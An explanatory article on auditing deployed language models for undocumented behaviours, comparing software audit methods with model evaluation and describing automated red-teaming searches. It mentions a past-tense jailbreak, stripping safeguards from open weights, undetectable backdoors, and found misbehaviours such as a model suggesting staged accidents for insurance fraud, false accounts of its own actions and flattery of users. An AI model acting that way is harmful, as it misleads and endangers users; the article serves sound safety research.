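# Auditing what deployed AI models can do: hidden behaviours, updates and recall-style inventories

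## What is a behavioural inventory of an AI model?

A behavioural inventory is a list of an AI model's known behaviours. For each behaviour, it gives the conditions under which it appears, how often it appears, which versions of the model have it, and the evidence for it. Developers need this information because, when they learn of a fault after release, they have to know which versions have it and in what circumstances before they can correct, disable or withdraw anything.

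Most products have a design from which such a list can start, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not. Developers train them on data, observe what they do, and publish part of what they find as documentation. An undocumented function is a capability or behaviour of a released model that is missing from its documentation.

### Functions nobody wrote

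A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are learned numbers. A large model has billions of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the weights get their values. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its output when it is wrong. Post-training adjusts them further, either with chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. No one writes a line such as "apologise when the user objects". The developer chooses the data and the scoring rules, then observes the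 model to find out what behaviour they produced.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one harmless behaviour to its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is roughly 78 times the rate per response in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creature words.

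The model's mentions of goblins, which nobody had asked for, spread beyond the setting where the scoring had rewarded them. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI infers from its own records that the style transferred, and that the use of model outputs in later training data helped it spread. The explanation came months after users first complained, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

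### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whether or not it usually does. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions. The two need separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, points out that completing a task in a test is weak evidence about when a system will attempt it elsewhere, or how reliably it will succeed.

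Google's Gemma 3 27B shows the difference. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave this model and eight others a range of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer for three to eight turns. A judge model scored the frustration expressed in each response from 0 to 10, with 5 and above counting as high. In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of Gemma's runs reached that level, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The worst responses were incoherent strings of capitals, apologies and emoji. A second judge model rescored 260 responses and was within one point of the first in 78% of cases, so the scale is rough, but the gap between model families is far too wide to be explained by noise in the scoring.

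The capability to express despair is unremarkable in a model trained on human writing, which contains plenty of it. Soligo and colleagues compared the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families before and after post-training by giving each model the opening of a response and letting it continue. The base models behaved much alike, but post-training increased the propensity to express frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma introduced high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Further training on just 280 pairs of better and worse answers cut Gemma's high-frustration rate across the evaluations from 35% to 0.3%, with no measured loss in mathematics or reasoning.

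A model's propensity for a behaviour B is the probability P(B | θ, c), where θ is the model's weights and c is everything else that is fixed when it runs (the input, the instructions and the settings). The model is capable of B if this probability is appreciable for at least one c. One positive test can therefore establish a capability, while a negative test shows only that the probability is low at the c the tester chose.

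### The weights and the deployed system

Much of c lies outside the conversation, in software that users never see. A deployed system consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), the sampling settings, any filters, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

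The sampling settings on that list may determine whether Gemma's breakdowns appear at all. Before the software picks a token, it can discard the unlikely ones. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A contributor to a community wiki of rare language-model behaviours tried to reproduce the breakdowns in Gemma 3 27B and reported that they appeared only with both limits off. According to the same entry, many companies that host the model now apply limits of about k = 64 and p = 0.95. A tester who used one of those hosts might correctly report no breakdowns in that system, but would be wrong to conclude that the model's weights can't produce them.

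This is one person's attempt and reports no rates, but a mechanism is easy to imagine. Suppose the limits remove tokens that together hold 1% of the probability at each step. Over an answer of 300 tokens, unrestricted sampling then picks at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and each odd word becomes part of the text that the model continues. The researchers' shorter write-up, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, reports that frustration fell substantially when they replaced the model's earlier answers with a filler line, which fits this explanation. To test the guess, someone still needs to run both settings side by side and publish the counts.

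Other behaviours are much less sensitive to sampling. Gemma 4, the successor to Gemma 3, falls into repetition when asked for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series or the 88 constellations. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops at rates as high as 95%, which persisted after rewording the prompt, switching the software that runs the model, and trying most sampling adjustments. An auditor cannot know in advance how sensitive a newly found behaviour is to sampling, so nobody can check a claim like "Gemma 3 breaks down when contradicted" until it includes the settings used.

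The system prompt and the user's messages also affect a model's behaviour. When Soligo and colleagues added reassuring sentences to the user's messages in three-turn conversations, Gemma's mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. OpenAI used an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so users can bring the goblins back without changing the weights.

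### Three kinds of undocumented function

Some capabilities are missing from an inventory because nobody has tested for them. A general-purpose model accepts any request that a person can put into words, so testers can try only a sample. The tools and methods used with a model also improve after testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A new harness may let a model complete a task it failed at release, even if its weights have not changed. In a few fields, testers have a reason to hold back, because checking for a dangerous capability can mean asking the model to do something dangerous.

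Other behaviours need a trigger, a feature of the input or context that makes them appear. Rejection triggers Gemma's frustration. *Gemma Needs Help* reports that frustration dropped to near zero, even on the impossible puzzles, when the researchers replaced "Wrong, try again" with "Ok". Repetition also matters. With questions drawn from real chat logs, no model reached a score of 5 before the third turn, so a test that asked each question only once would have missed the behaviour. Nobody planted this trigger or tried to conceal it, but the behaviour still counts as hidden, because hidden behaviours are those that ordinary testing does not show, whether because they are rare, because they are conditional, or because the model denies them.

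Update-dependent functions appear, disappear or change when a developer changes the weights or another part of the deployed system. Gemma's breakdowns, for example, faded. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah (2026) gave Gemma 4 the same rejections. The frustration in its replies still rose with each turn, but to far lower levels. They then rewrote six earlier turns to sound frustrated. Gemma 3 continued in that tone, while Gemma 4's frustration scores fell back. They found no clear reason for the change.

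Updates can also make a model worse in ways that nobody is testing for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still close to those of more reliable models.

An update can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a configuration error that the company introduced on some of its servers on 25 August 2025. For up to nine days, a few users who wrote to Claude in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Customers using the same models through other companies' cloud platforms were not affected. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

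The categories overlap. The goblins had a trigger, in the Nerdy prompt, and they also changed from one version to the next.

### Who holds the weights, and who can look inside

Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log and filter those requests, and can change or withdraw the model at will. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and no one can recall the copies.

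*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that users of open-weight models can switch off any safeguard outside the weights and fine-tune away those inside. Users have already produced thousands of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and no central party can monitor how people use them.

Hosted models and open-weight models each pose a problem for an inventory. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. In the wiki's entry on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, the contributor reports being unable to determine which version was the worst, because OpenAI seems to have altered the model several times before retiring it. Open weights don't change once released, so anyone can repeat the Gemma sampling test years later. But every altered copy is a new model, and the original's inventory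 may not apply to it.

What an auditor can find also depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for outside assessment of AI companies, defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. The paper classes training data and logs separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, so it is worth asking whether a claim of white-box access includes it. In the goblin case, outsiders with black-box access could count mentions of the creatures, but finding the cause required the training outputs and their scores. Third parties often get only black-box access, and at the developer's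 discretion.

Auditors also have difficulty judging their own methods. If they search an ordinary model and find nothing, the method may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore test audit methods on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. However, an implanted flaw may differ from one that arises by accident. This is partly why Dhoot and Shah value the Gemma breakdowns, a natural failure that "no one explicitly optimized for".

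### Why "full" is an aim

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the behaviours and capabilities relevant to the contexts under assessment from those that evaluation has adequately characterised. With a full inventory, the two sets would be the same. An auditor can list what has been characterised, but nobody has a list of everything relevant, because that depends on what people will ask the model, which tools it will have, and which updates it will have received.

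Exhaustive testing cannot produce a behavioural inventory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty tokens, even without varying the settings, adding a second turn or connecting a tool. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and a model responds to many of the rest in similar ways, so testers can generalise from samples, but it is hard to know how far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, a change that few people would have thought to test separately.

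Existing lists are incomplete in different ways. The community wiki covers a wide range of behaviours, from treating any date in 2026 as fiction to being unable to repeat odd strings known as "glitch tokens". Its founder wanted to turn it into an evaluation that others could rerun, but had not found the time. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic and catalogues over 1,300 patterns, but it covers only what a single user prompt can bring out. This excludes a breakdown that takes several rejections to develop.

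## Which software audit methods still work on learned weights?

Auditors were looking for undocumented functions in software long before language models existed. A programmer might have left in a debugging shortcut or planted a hidden login. The methods for finding these depend on three properties of code that learned weights mostly lack: people can read it, it divides into parts with separate jobs, and each input runs only some of those parts.

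| Method | What it relies on in code | What happens with weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review and static analysis | Each line has a meaning that a reader can work out | The code is generic, and single weights have no readable meaning |
| Tracing to requirements | Someone wrote each part for a stated reason | No requirement corresponds to a particular weight |
| Structural coverage | An untested function leaves some code unexecuted | Almost every input uses almost all the weights |
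| Fuzzing | Failures are easy to recognise | Inputs are easy to generate, but bad answers are hard to recognise |
| Formal verification | A precise specification and a manageable program | It works for narrow properties of fairly small networks |
| Bill of materials | Known faults belong to identifiable components | It identifies models and datasets but not the resulting behaviour |
| Hashes, signatures and malware scans | The product is a set of files | They work as before, but reveal nothing about behaviour |

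### Reading the code

In a code review, one programmer reads code that another wrote. Static analysis automates part of this work with a tool that examines the source code without running it and flags problems such as user input that could reach a database command unchecked. Both methods work because the programming language defines what each line does. A reviewer can therefore find a hidden login by reading the line that accepts the password "letmein", even if nobody ever types that password.

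The software that runs a language model consists largely of instructions for multiplying big tables of numbers, and models with the same architecture can share all of it. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B differ in how readily they express frustration. That difference comes from their 27 billion weights, so a reviewer could not explain it by comparing the code that runs them. Reading one weight per second would take about 850 years and reveal little, because the effect of each weight depends on the input and on the other weights. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that a planted backdoor can go undetected by an inspector who has all the weights.

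### Requirements and coverage in aviation

Aviation has a well-developed way to expose functions that nobody asked for. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve airborne software. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and derive their tests from the requirements. According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the reasoning is that if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, software that meets them is safe. The standard leaves it to other processes to get the requirements right.

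Tests derived from requirements generally reveal a required function that the programmers failed to build, but they generally miss a function built without a requirement. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) illustrates this with two overlapping areas, one for the requirements and one for the implementation. Structural coverage analysis helps find the unrequired functions by recording which parts of the code the tests ran.

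Suppose a programmer adds a branch that silences an altitude warning on the aircraft with serial number 4711. No requirement covers this branch, so no test runs it. The coverage tool lists its lines as unexecuted, and someone then has to explain why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook entry on code coverage, allows four explanations: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is extraneous, or the code is deactivated and meant for another configuration.

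The amount of coverage that DO-178C demands depends on how serious a failure would be. At Level D it demands none. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out each possible way. At Level A, they must show in addition that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A and (B or C)", which has eight combinations of true and false. Four tests are enough:

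| A | B | C | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. Holloway describes this rule as a compromise, because the standard's committee wanted tests to explore all the logic but considered full truth tables impractical.

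Even in code, test coverage doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault in a line that runs. For weights, coverage can't distinguish thorough testing from poor testing at all. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so one test case can produce 100% coverage. A network that had learned to ignore altitude on aircraft 4711 would perform the same multiplications for that aircraft as for every other, so there would be no unexecuted lines to investigate. Some large language models skip blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. A tool could record which experts a test set never used, but an expert doesn't have a distinct function in the way a branch of code does.

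Tracing also fails, because nobody can link a requirement to particular weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks developers to trace the process instead, including which data they collected, how they prepared it, and which training run produced each version of the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that a standard built on process provides too little evidence about the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects measured evidence, such as the expected error, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and data that cover the whole domain of valid inputs. An engineer can specify that domain for a network that takes altitude and aircraft weight as inputs, but for a chatbot it includes any text.

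Aviation has moved cautiously. The FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. DO-178C requires no structural coverage for Level D functions like this one, so the case doesn't solve the problem of structural coverage for neural networks. EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at Levels A or B. A joint European and American standard, ED-324, was due in mid-2026 and will initially cover only Levels C and D. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the European body helping to write the standard, still lists it as under development.

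### Russia's search for undeclared capabilities

In June 1999, Russia's State Technical Commission approved a software certification scheme aimed at undocumented functions. Гостехкомиссия's *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* ("Protection against unauthorised access to information", 1999) sets out the rules, which covered Russian and imported software that protects restricted information, except cryptographic software. It defines an undeclared capability as a function that the documentation omits or misdescribes and that someone could use to compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information. This definition includes accidental functions as well as deliberate implants, but excludes harmless ones.

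The scheme had four levels of control. At the lowest, for confidential information, the developer handed over the source code and documentation. The laboratory computed a checksum for every file, which is a short number calculated from the file's contents and used to detect changes. It also checked that no source files were missing or superfluous and that the source matched the executable program.

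Software that protected state secrets had to meet at least the next level. At that level, the laboratory also mapped the program's procedures, the links between them and the possible execution routes, then ran the program and compared the actual routes with the map. For top-secret information, the analysis went down to individual branches. The laboratory checked the source code against a list of potentially dangerous constructs, drew flowcharts from the code, and compared them with the developer's explanation of how the program worked. The highest level also required certified compilers, which turn source code into an executable, and a search for dangerous constructs by meaning as well as form.

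An auditor who applied this scheme to a language model could complete the checksums but not the other checks. Those depend on what the rules call functional objects, which are procedures, branches and other parts that each carry out a complete piece of the algorithm. Weights have no agreed division into such parts. An auditor also can't call a weight superfluous, as they could a source file, because no one knows all the functions the weight serves.

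The rough equivalent of checking source code against an executable is to repeat the training on the same data and compare the resulting weights. For a large model, this costs about as much as the original training. The two sets of weights may also differ without any tampering, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

### Neuron coverage

One attempt to rescue structural coverage counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a unit in a network that combines its inputs, using weights, into one number called its activation. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues treated a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushed its activation above a threshold t. For a test set T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

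NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : aₙ(x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. On the networks they studied, which classified images, steered cars and detected malware, a few inputs were enough to run all the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons. The new measure therefore had room to tell a thin test set from a thorough one.

DeepXplore also used neuron coverage to search for errors. It took several networks trained for the same task and altered an input until the networks disagreed, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. Darkening a photograph of a road, for example, could make one driving network steer left while the others steered right. The search found thousands of errors. Other researchers soon proposed finer-grained versions of neuron coverage.

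A testing method that raises neuron coverage may find errors for reasons other than the coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by modifying existing algorithms for generating test inputs so that they also promoted neuron coverage. Test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs, and produced errors that favoured certain output classes. These results gave developers no reason to use neuron coverage as a target.

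A likely reason is that neurons don't correspond to functions. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and one behaviour can depend on a pattern across thousands of neurons. A test set might activate every neuron at some point without producing the combination behind a particular behaviour. Testing every combination is infeasible for any network of useful size, because n neurons that are each on or off have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

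### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also use coverage as a guide, keeping any input that reaches new code and making variations on it. Fuzzing requires very little knowledge of what the program is for, because a crash is a fault in almost any program.

Generating odd inputs for a language model is even easier, but wrong answers are hard to spot because they are usually as fluent as correct ones. DeepXplore avoided this problem by comparing networks with each other, but that method misses any fault they all share. Testers can also ask the same question in two wordings and look for contradictions, or have another model judge the answers.

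If a behaviour is rare enough, the judge's false alarms outnumber the real cases. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 answers and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. A million answers would contain about ten real cases, but the judge would also flag roughly 10,000 normal answers. A person or a better judge would then have to separate the two. Fuzzing still works in its original form on the programs that load model files, split text into tokens or decode images, because those programs are ordinary code and do crash.

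### Formal verification

Testing checks selected inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The property that researchers most often try to prove about neural networks is local robustness. Let f_j(x) be the score that an image classifier gives to class j for input x, and suppose that it assigns the image x₀ to class c. The classifier is robust around x₀, within a distance ε, if

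for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class j ≠ c, f_c(x) > f_j(x).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. In words, changing the pixel values by at most ε each cannot alter the classification.

A verifier can't try every input, so it calculates limits on what each neuron can output. For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is |x|, which never exceeds 1. Each neuron alone can output anything from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 for their sum. This limit is correct but too loose, because it ignores that the two neurons are never active together. A verifier can fix this by treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases and finding the exact limit in each. But with n neurons that might be on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, and much of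 the research aims to tighten the limits so that fewer splits are needed.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. A newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, and its developers say it can handle networks with millions of parameters. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though only for tightly limited changes to an image. Gemma 3 27B has nearly 200 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and it generates text token by token, with each choice feeding into the next computation.

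Verification may face worse obstacles than size. Someone has to state the property in advance, and nobody has a formula for "gives no unsafe medical advice". Small numerical changes are also a more meaningful test for pixels than for words, since adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that ought to change the answer. Above all, a proof covers only the property the auditor specified, and an undocumented function is often one that nobody thought to ask about. The method suits a component with a few numerical inputs and clear limits, such as the cruising-altitude network. For large language models, testers have to settle for statistical bounds on how often a behaviour occurs.

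### What interpretability offers instead of reading

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal computations represent. In one common approach, researchers train a second network to break activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a programming error. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the output changes. If this worked completely, an auditor could list a model's features much as a code reviewer lists procedures.

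*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method that resembles following one run of a program in a debugger. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found features for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. But even for short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

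Also in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether features extracted with sparse autoencoders, a widely used method, helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simpler method, the linear probe, did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples of what it should detect. It can be accurate and need little compute, but an auditor can train one only for a behaviour that already has a name and some examples. Lists of features were attractive because they might reveal behaviours that nobody had yet named or found examples of.

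In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models are the nearest thing to readable weights, but sparsity makes a model less capable for its size, and the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

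*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an internal difference between two versions of a model may be unrelated to the difference in their behaviour. Among other criteria, it proposes that explanations should hold when prompts are paraphrased, pass placebo controls that rule out ordinary training drift, and predict the effect of intervening on the proposed cause. The Dallas experiment meets the last of these criteria for one prompt. An inventory needs evidence that holds across many prompts, so for now interpretability is better suited to investigating a suspected behaviour than to certifying that a model has no others.

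### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their suppliers and versions. Its value became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library embedded in a vast number of programs. A company with a complete list could look up which of its products contained the faulty versions instead of having to search for them.

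AI bills of materials list models and datasets as well as software components. Two established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for them in 2023 and 2024 respectively. An entry can record a model's name, version, architecture and licence, the model it was fine-tuned from, and the data used in training. If a developer later finds a fault in a base model, the entries show which products to check.

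An inventory of the products built on a faulty model does not show which of them have the fault. A program that includes a faulty library contains the faulty code, even if it never runs it, but a fine-tuned model may have kept a behaviour of its base model, lost it, or acquired a different one. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, borrow a comparison with soup. Once the ingredients have blended, it is hard to say which one is responsible for the taste, and the combination may be responsible.

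OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins apparently spread in part through training on model outputs. A bill of materials that recorded which model produced which training data would have given investigators a list of later models to test, though they would still have had to count mentions of goblins in each model's outputs.

### What carries over to AI systems

The Russian scheme's checksums work on weights as well as on source code. Modern cryptographic hashes do the same job more securely, because changing one bit of a file gives a completely different hash and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. An auditor who records the hash of the tested weights can later check whether a deployed copy is identical. But a different hash doesn't show how much the change matters. The hash changes when a model is trained to be dangerous, but also when it is converted to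 lower numerical precision, even if users notice nothing. People outside the company that hosts a model usually can't compute a hash at all and have to trust what the company tells them.

Digital signatures add evidence of who published a model file, and provenance records link it to the data and training run that produced it. An engineer who finds an odd behaviour in one version can use those records to look for the cause. The records are only as trustworthy as the person who keeps them, and a model can have functions that nobody has documented even if its training was carefully recorded.

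Malware scans check model files for harmful code, but they don't examine the model's learned behaviour. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run arbitrary commands when someone loads the file, regardless of what the weights contain. Scanners look for suspicious commands but can miss them. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, that the site's scanner had failed to detect. Safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code, removes this risk.

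The harness around a model is ordinary software, so reviewers can read it, trace it to requirements and measure its test coverage. They can establish which tools the model may call, whose permissions it uses, and whether a filter runs before or after a message reaches the user. These controls often matter more than the model's tendencies, because a model without access to a payment system can't send a payment through it. Aviation engineers use a similar division in run-time assurance, one of the strategies assessed in *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026). A monitor checks the learned component while it operates, and a trusted backup can take over if the component's output leaves safe limits. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional means.

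Anyone with access can read a system prompt and compare it with last week's version, but its effect depends on the weights, so the reviewer also has to run the model with it. Many filters are learned models too, so they have all the problems described above.

Auditors also need to test a system's components together. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a mental-health crisis, and a language model drafts a therapeutic response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each component might have passed its own audit, and different companies may control them, so an auditor would need to send that message through the assembled system and log what each component passed to the next.

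## How do auditors search for behaviours nobody has listed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are good for comparing models, since every model gets the same questions, but they cover only what their designers thought to test. People discovered by trying out chatbots that some couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives this as an example of what trial and error turns up, and uses the term "unknown unknowns" for things that benchmark designers never think to include.

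Benchmarks are also tiny compared with real use. Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to some group of similar queries, and a model answers 30% of that group badly. A test of 10,000 ordinary queries has about a 90% chance of containing none from the group. A service that handles 10 million queries a day would give about 30 of these bad answers a day.

Auditors therefore search for failures instead of waiting for them to come up. Perez and colleagues described an early automated search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies this way, and also used the method to find replies that leaked memorised training data. Newer methods still have a generator, a target and a judge, but they differ in how much the auditors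 have to specify in advance.

### Searching for prompts

In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published WeirdChat, a catalogue of odd model behaviours. Chowdhury and colleagues searched six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. They looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false accounts of what the model had done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation.

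Auditors have searched in two ways. The black-box method generates many prompts, sends them to the model and checks the responses. The white-box method evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour. An evolutionary search generally makes variants of a prompt, keeps those that bring the model closer to the behaviour, and varies them again. Access to the weights helps because a program can measure progress before any response shows the behaviour, for instance by checking whether a new prompt makes such a response more probable.

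A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then uses a rubric of yes/no questions to classify whether each response shows the behaviour. One of the milder behaviours in the catalogue is making up a user's name. Its rubric might include the questions "Does the response address the user by name?" and "Did that name appear in the prompt?"

Good rubrics are hard to write because an automated search tends to find their gaps. The first rubric for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation, so a search could have filled the catalogue with sound advice about sprained ankles, wrongly listed as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore ran the search against a draft rubric and had a person label the transcripts it found. Where the judge disagreed with the person, an AI agent revised the rubric to match the person's labels. They repeated this until the judge and the person agreed consistently.

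The researchers next grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. Finally, a language model ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were, and each received an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. The catalogue contains 1,300-odd patterns and more than 175,000 annotated transcripts.

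In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question in Russian, though nothing in the prompt called for that. The question was about an overcrowded lifeboat, where throwing one passenger overboard would save the rest. The researchers have no good explanation for the switch. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the kinds of behaviour they were looking for, so a search can find things it wasn't designed to find. But a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, would get into the catalogue only by luck.

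An estimated rate of 1% means the model behaves this way in about 1 in 100 responses to those particular prompts, so a developer can't infer from it how many users will type anything similar.

### Searching for kinds of question

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of query that often make a model misbehave. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." An unseen query from a real user in one of these categories is likely to cause the same problem. A search that optimises individual prompts, by contrast, can end up with wording so specific that no user would ever repeat it.

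Rahn and colleagues began with 1.4 million user queries from public datasets. For each query, a language model listed ten attributes, such as its topic, tone, language or format. The researchers used these lists to train two models, one that generates plausible categories and one that writes realistic queries within a given category. As their standard of good behaviour, they took 12 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, including "The assistant should not be sexist." For each principle, they trained a reward model that gives a number r(x, y) for how badly the response y to the query x breaks that principle.

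The score of a category c is the average over k queries drawn from it:

R(c) = (1/k) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ), with k = 16 in their experiments.

One of the two search methods uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce higher-scoring categories. It doesn't train the query writer, so the queries stay varied and natural.

The other method needs no training during the search. It keeps the five worst query-response pairs found so far and asks a language model what the queries have in common. For example, the queries might all be about prison survival tools, ask for a list and ask for short descriptions. The program then writes new queries using different subsets of those attributes, along with some from random categories, and again keeps the five worst pairs. Attributes unrelated to the violations tend to drop out over repeated rounds.

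Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison when all three were limited to 102,400 queries to the target model. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against supporting illegal behaviour, the best category scored −1.6 with random sampling, 2.4 with reinforcement learning and 2.1 with the other method. The units are arbitrary, so these scores show that searching beats random sampling but don't give a violation rate. The same reward model guided the search and graded the result, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes.

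The comparison also counted queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. To find more surprising cases, the researchers added a filter that gives such queries the lowest possible score. With the filter on, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. When asked for "grey market" car businesses (unofficial but legal trade), Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, among other things, staging accidents for insurance money.

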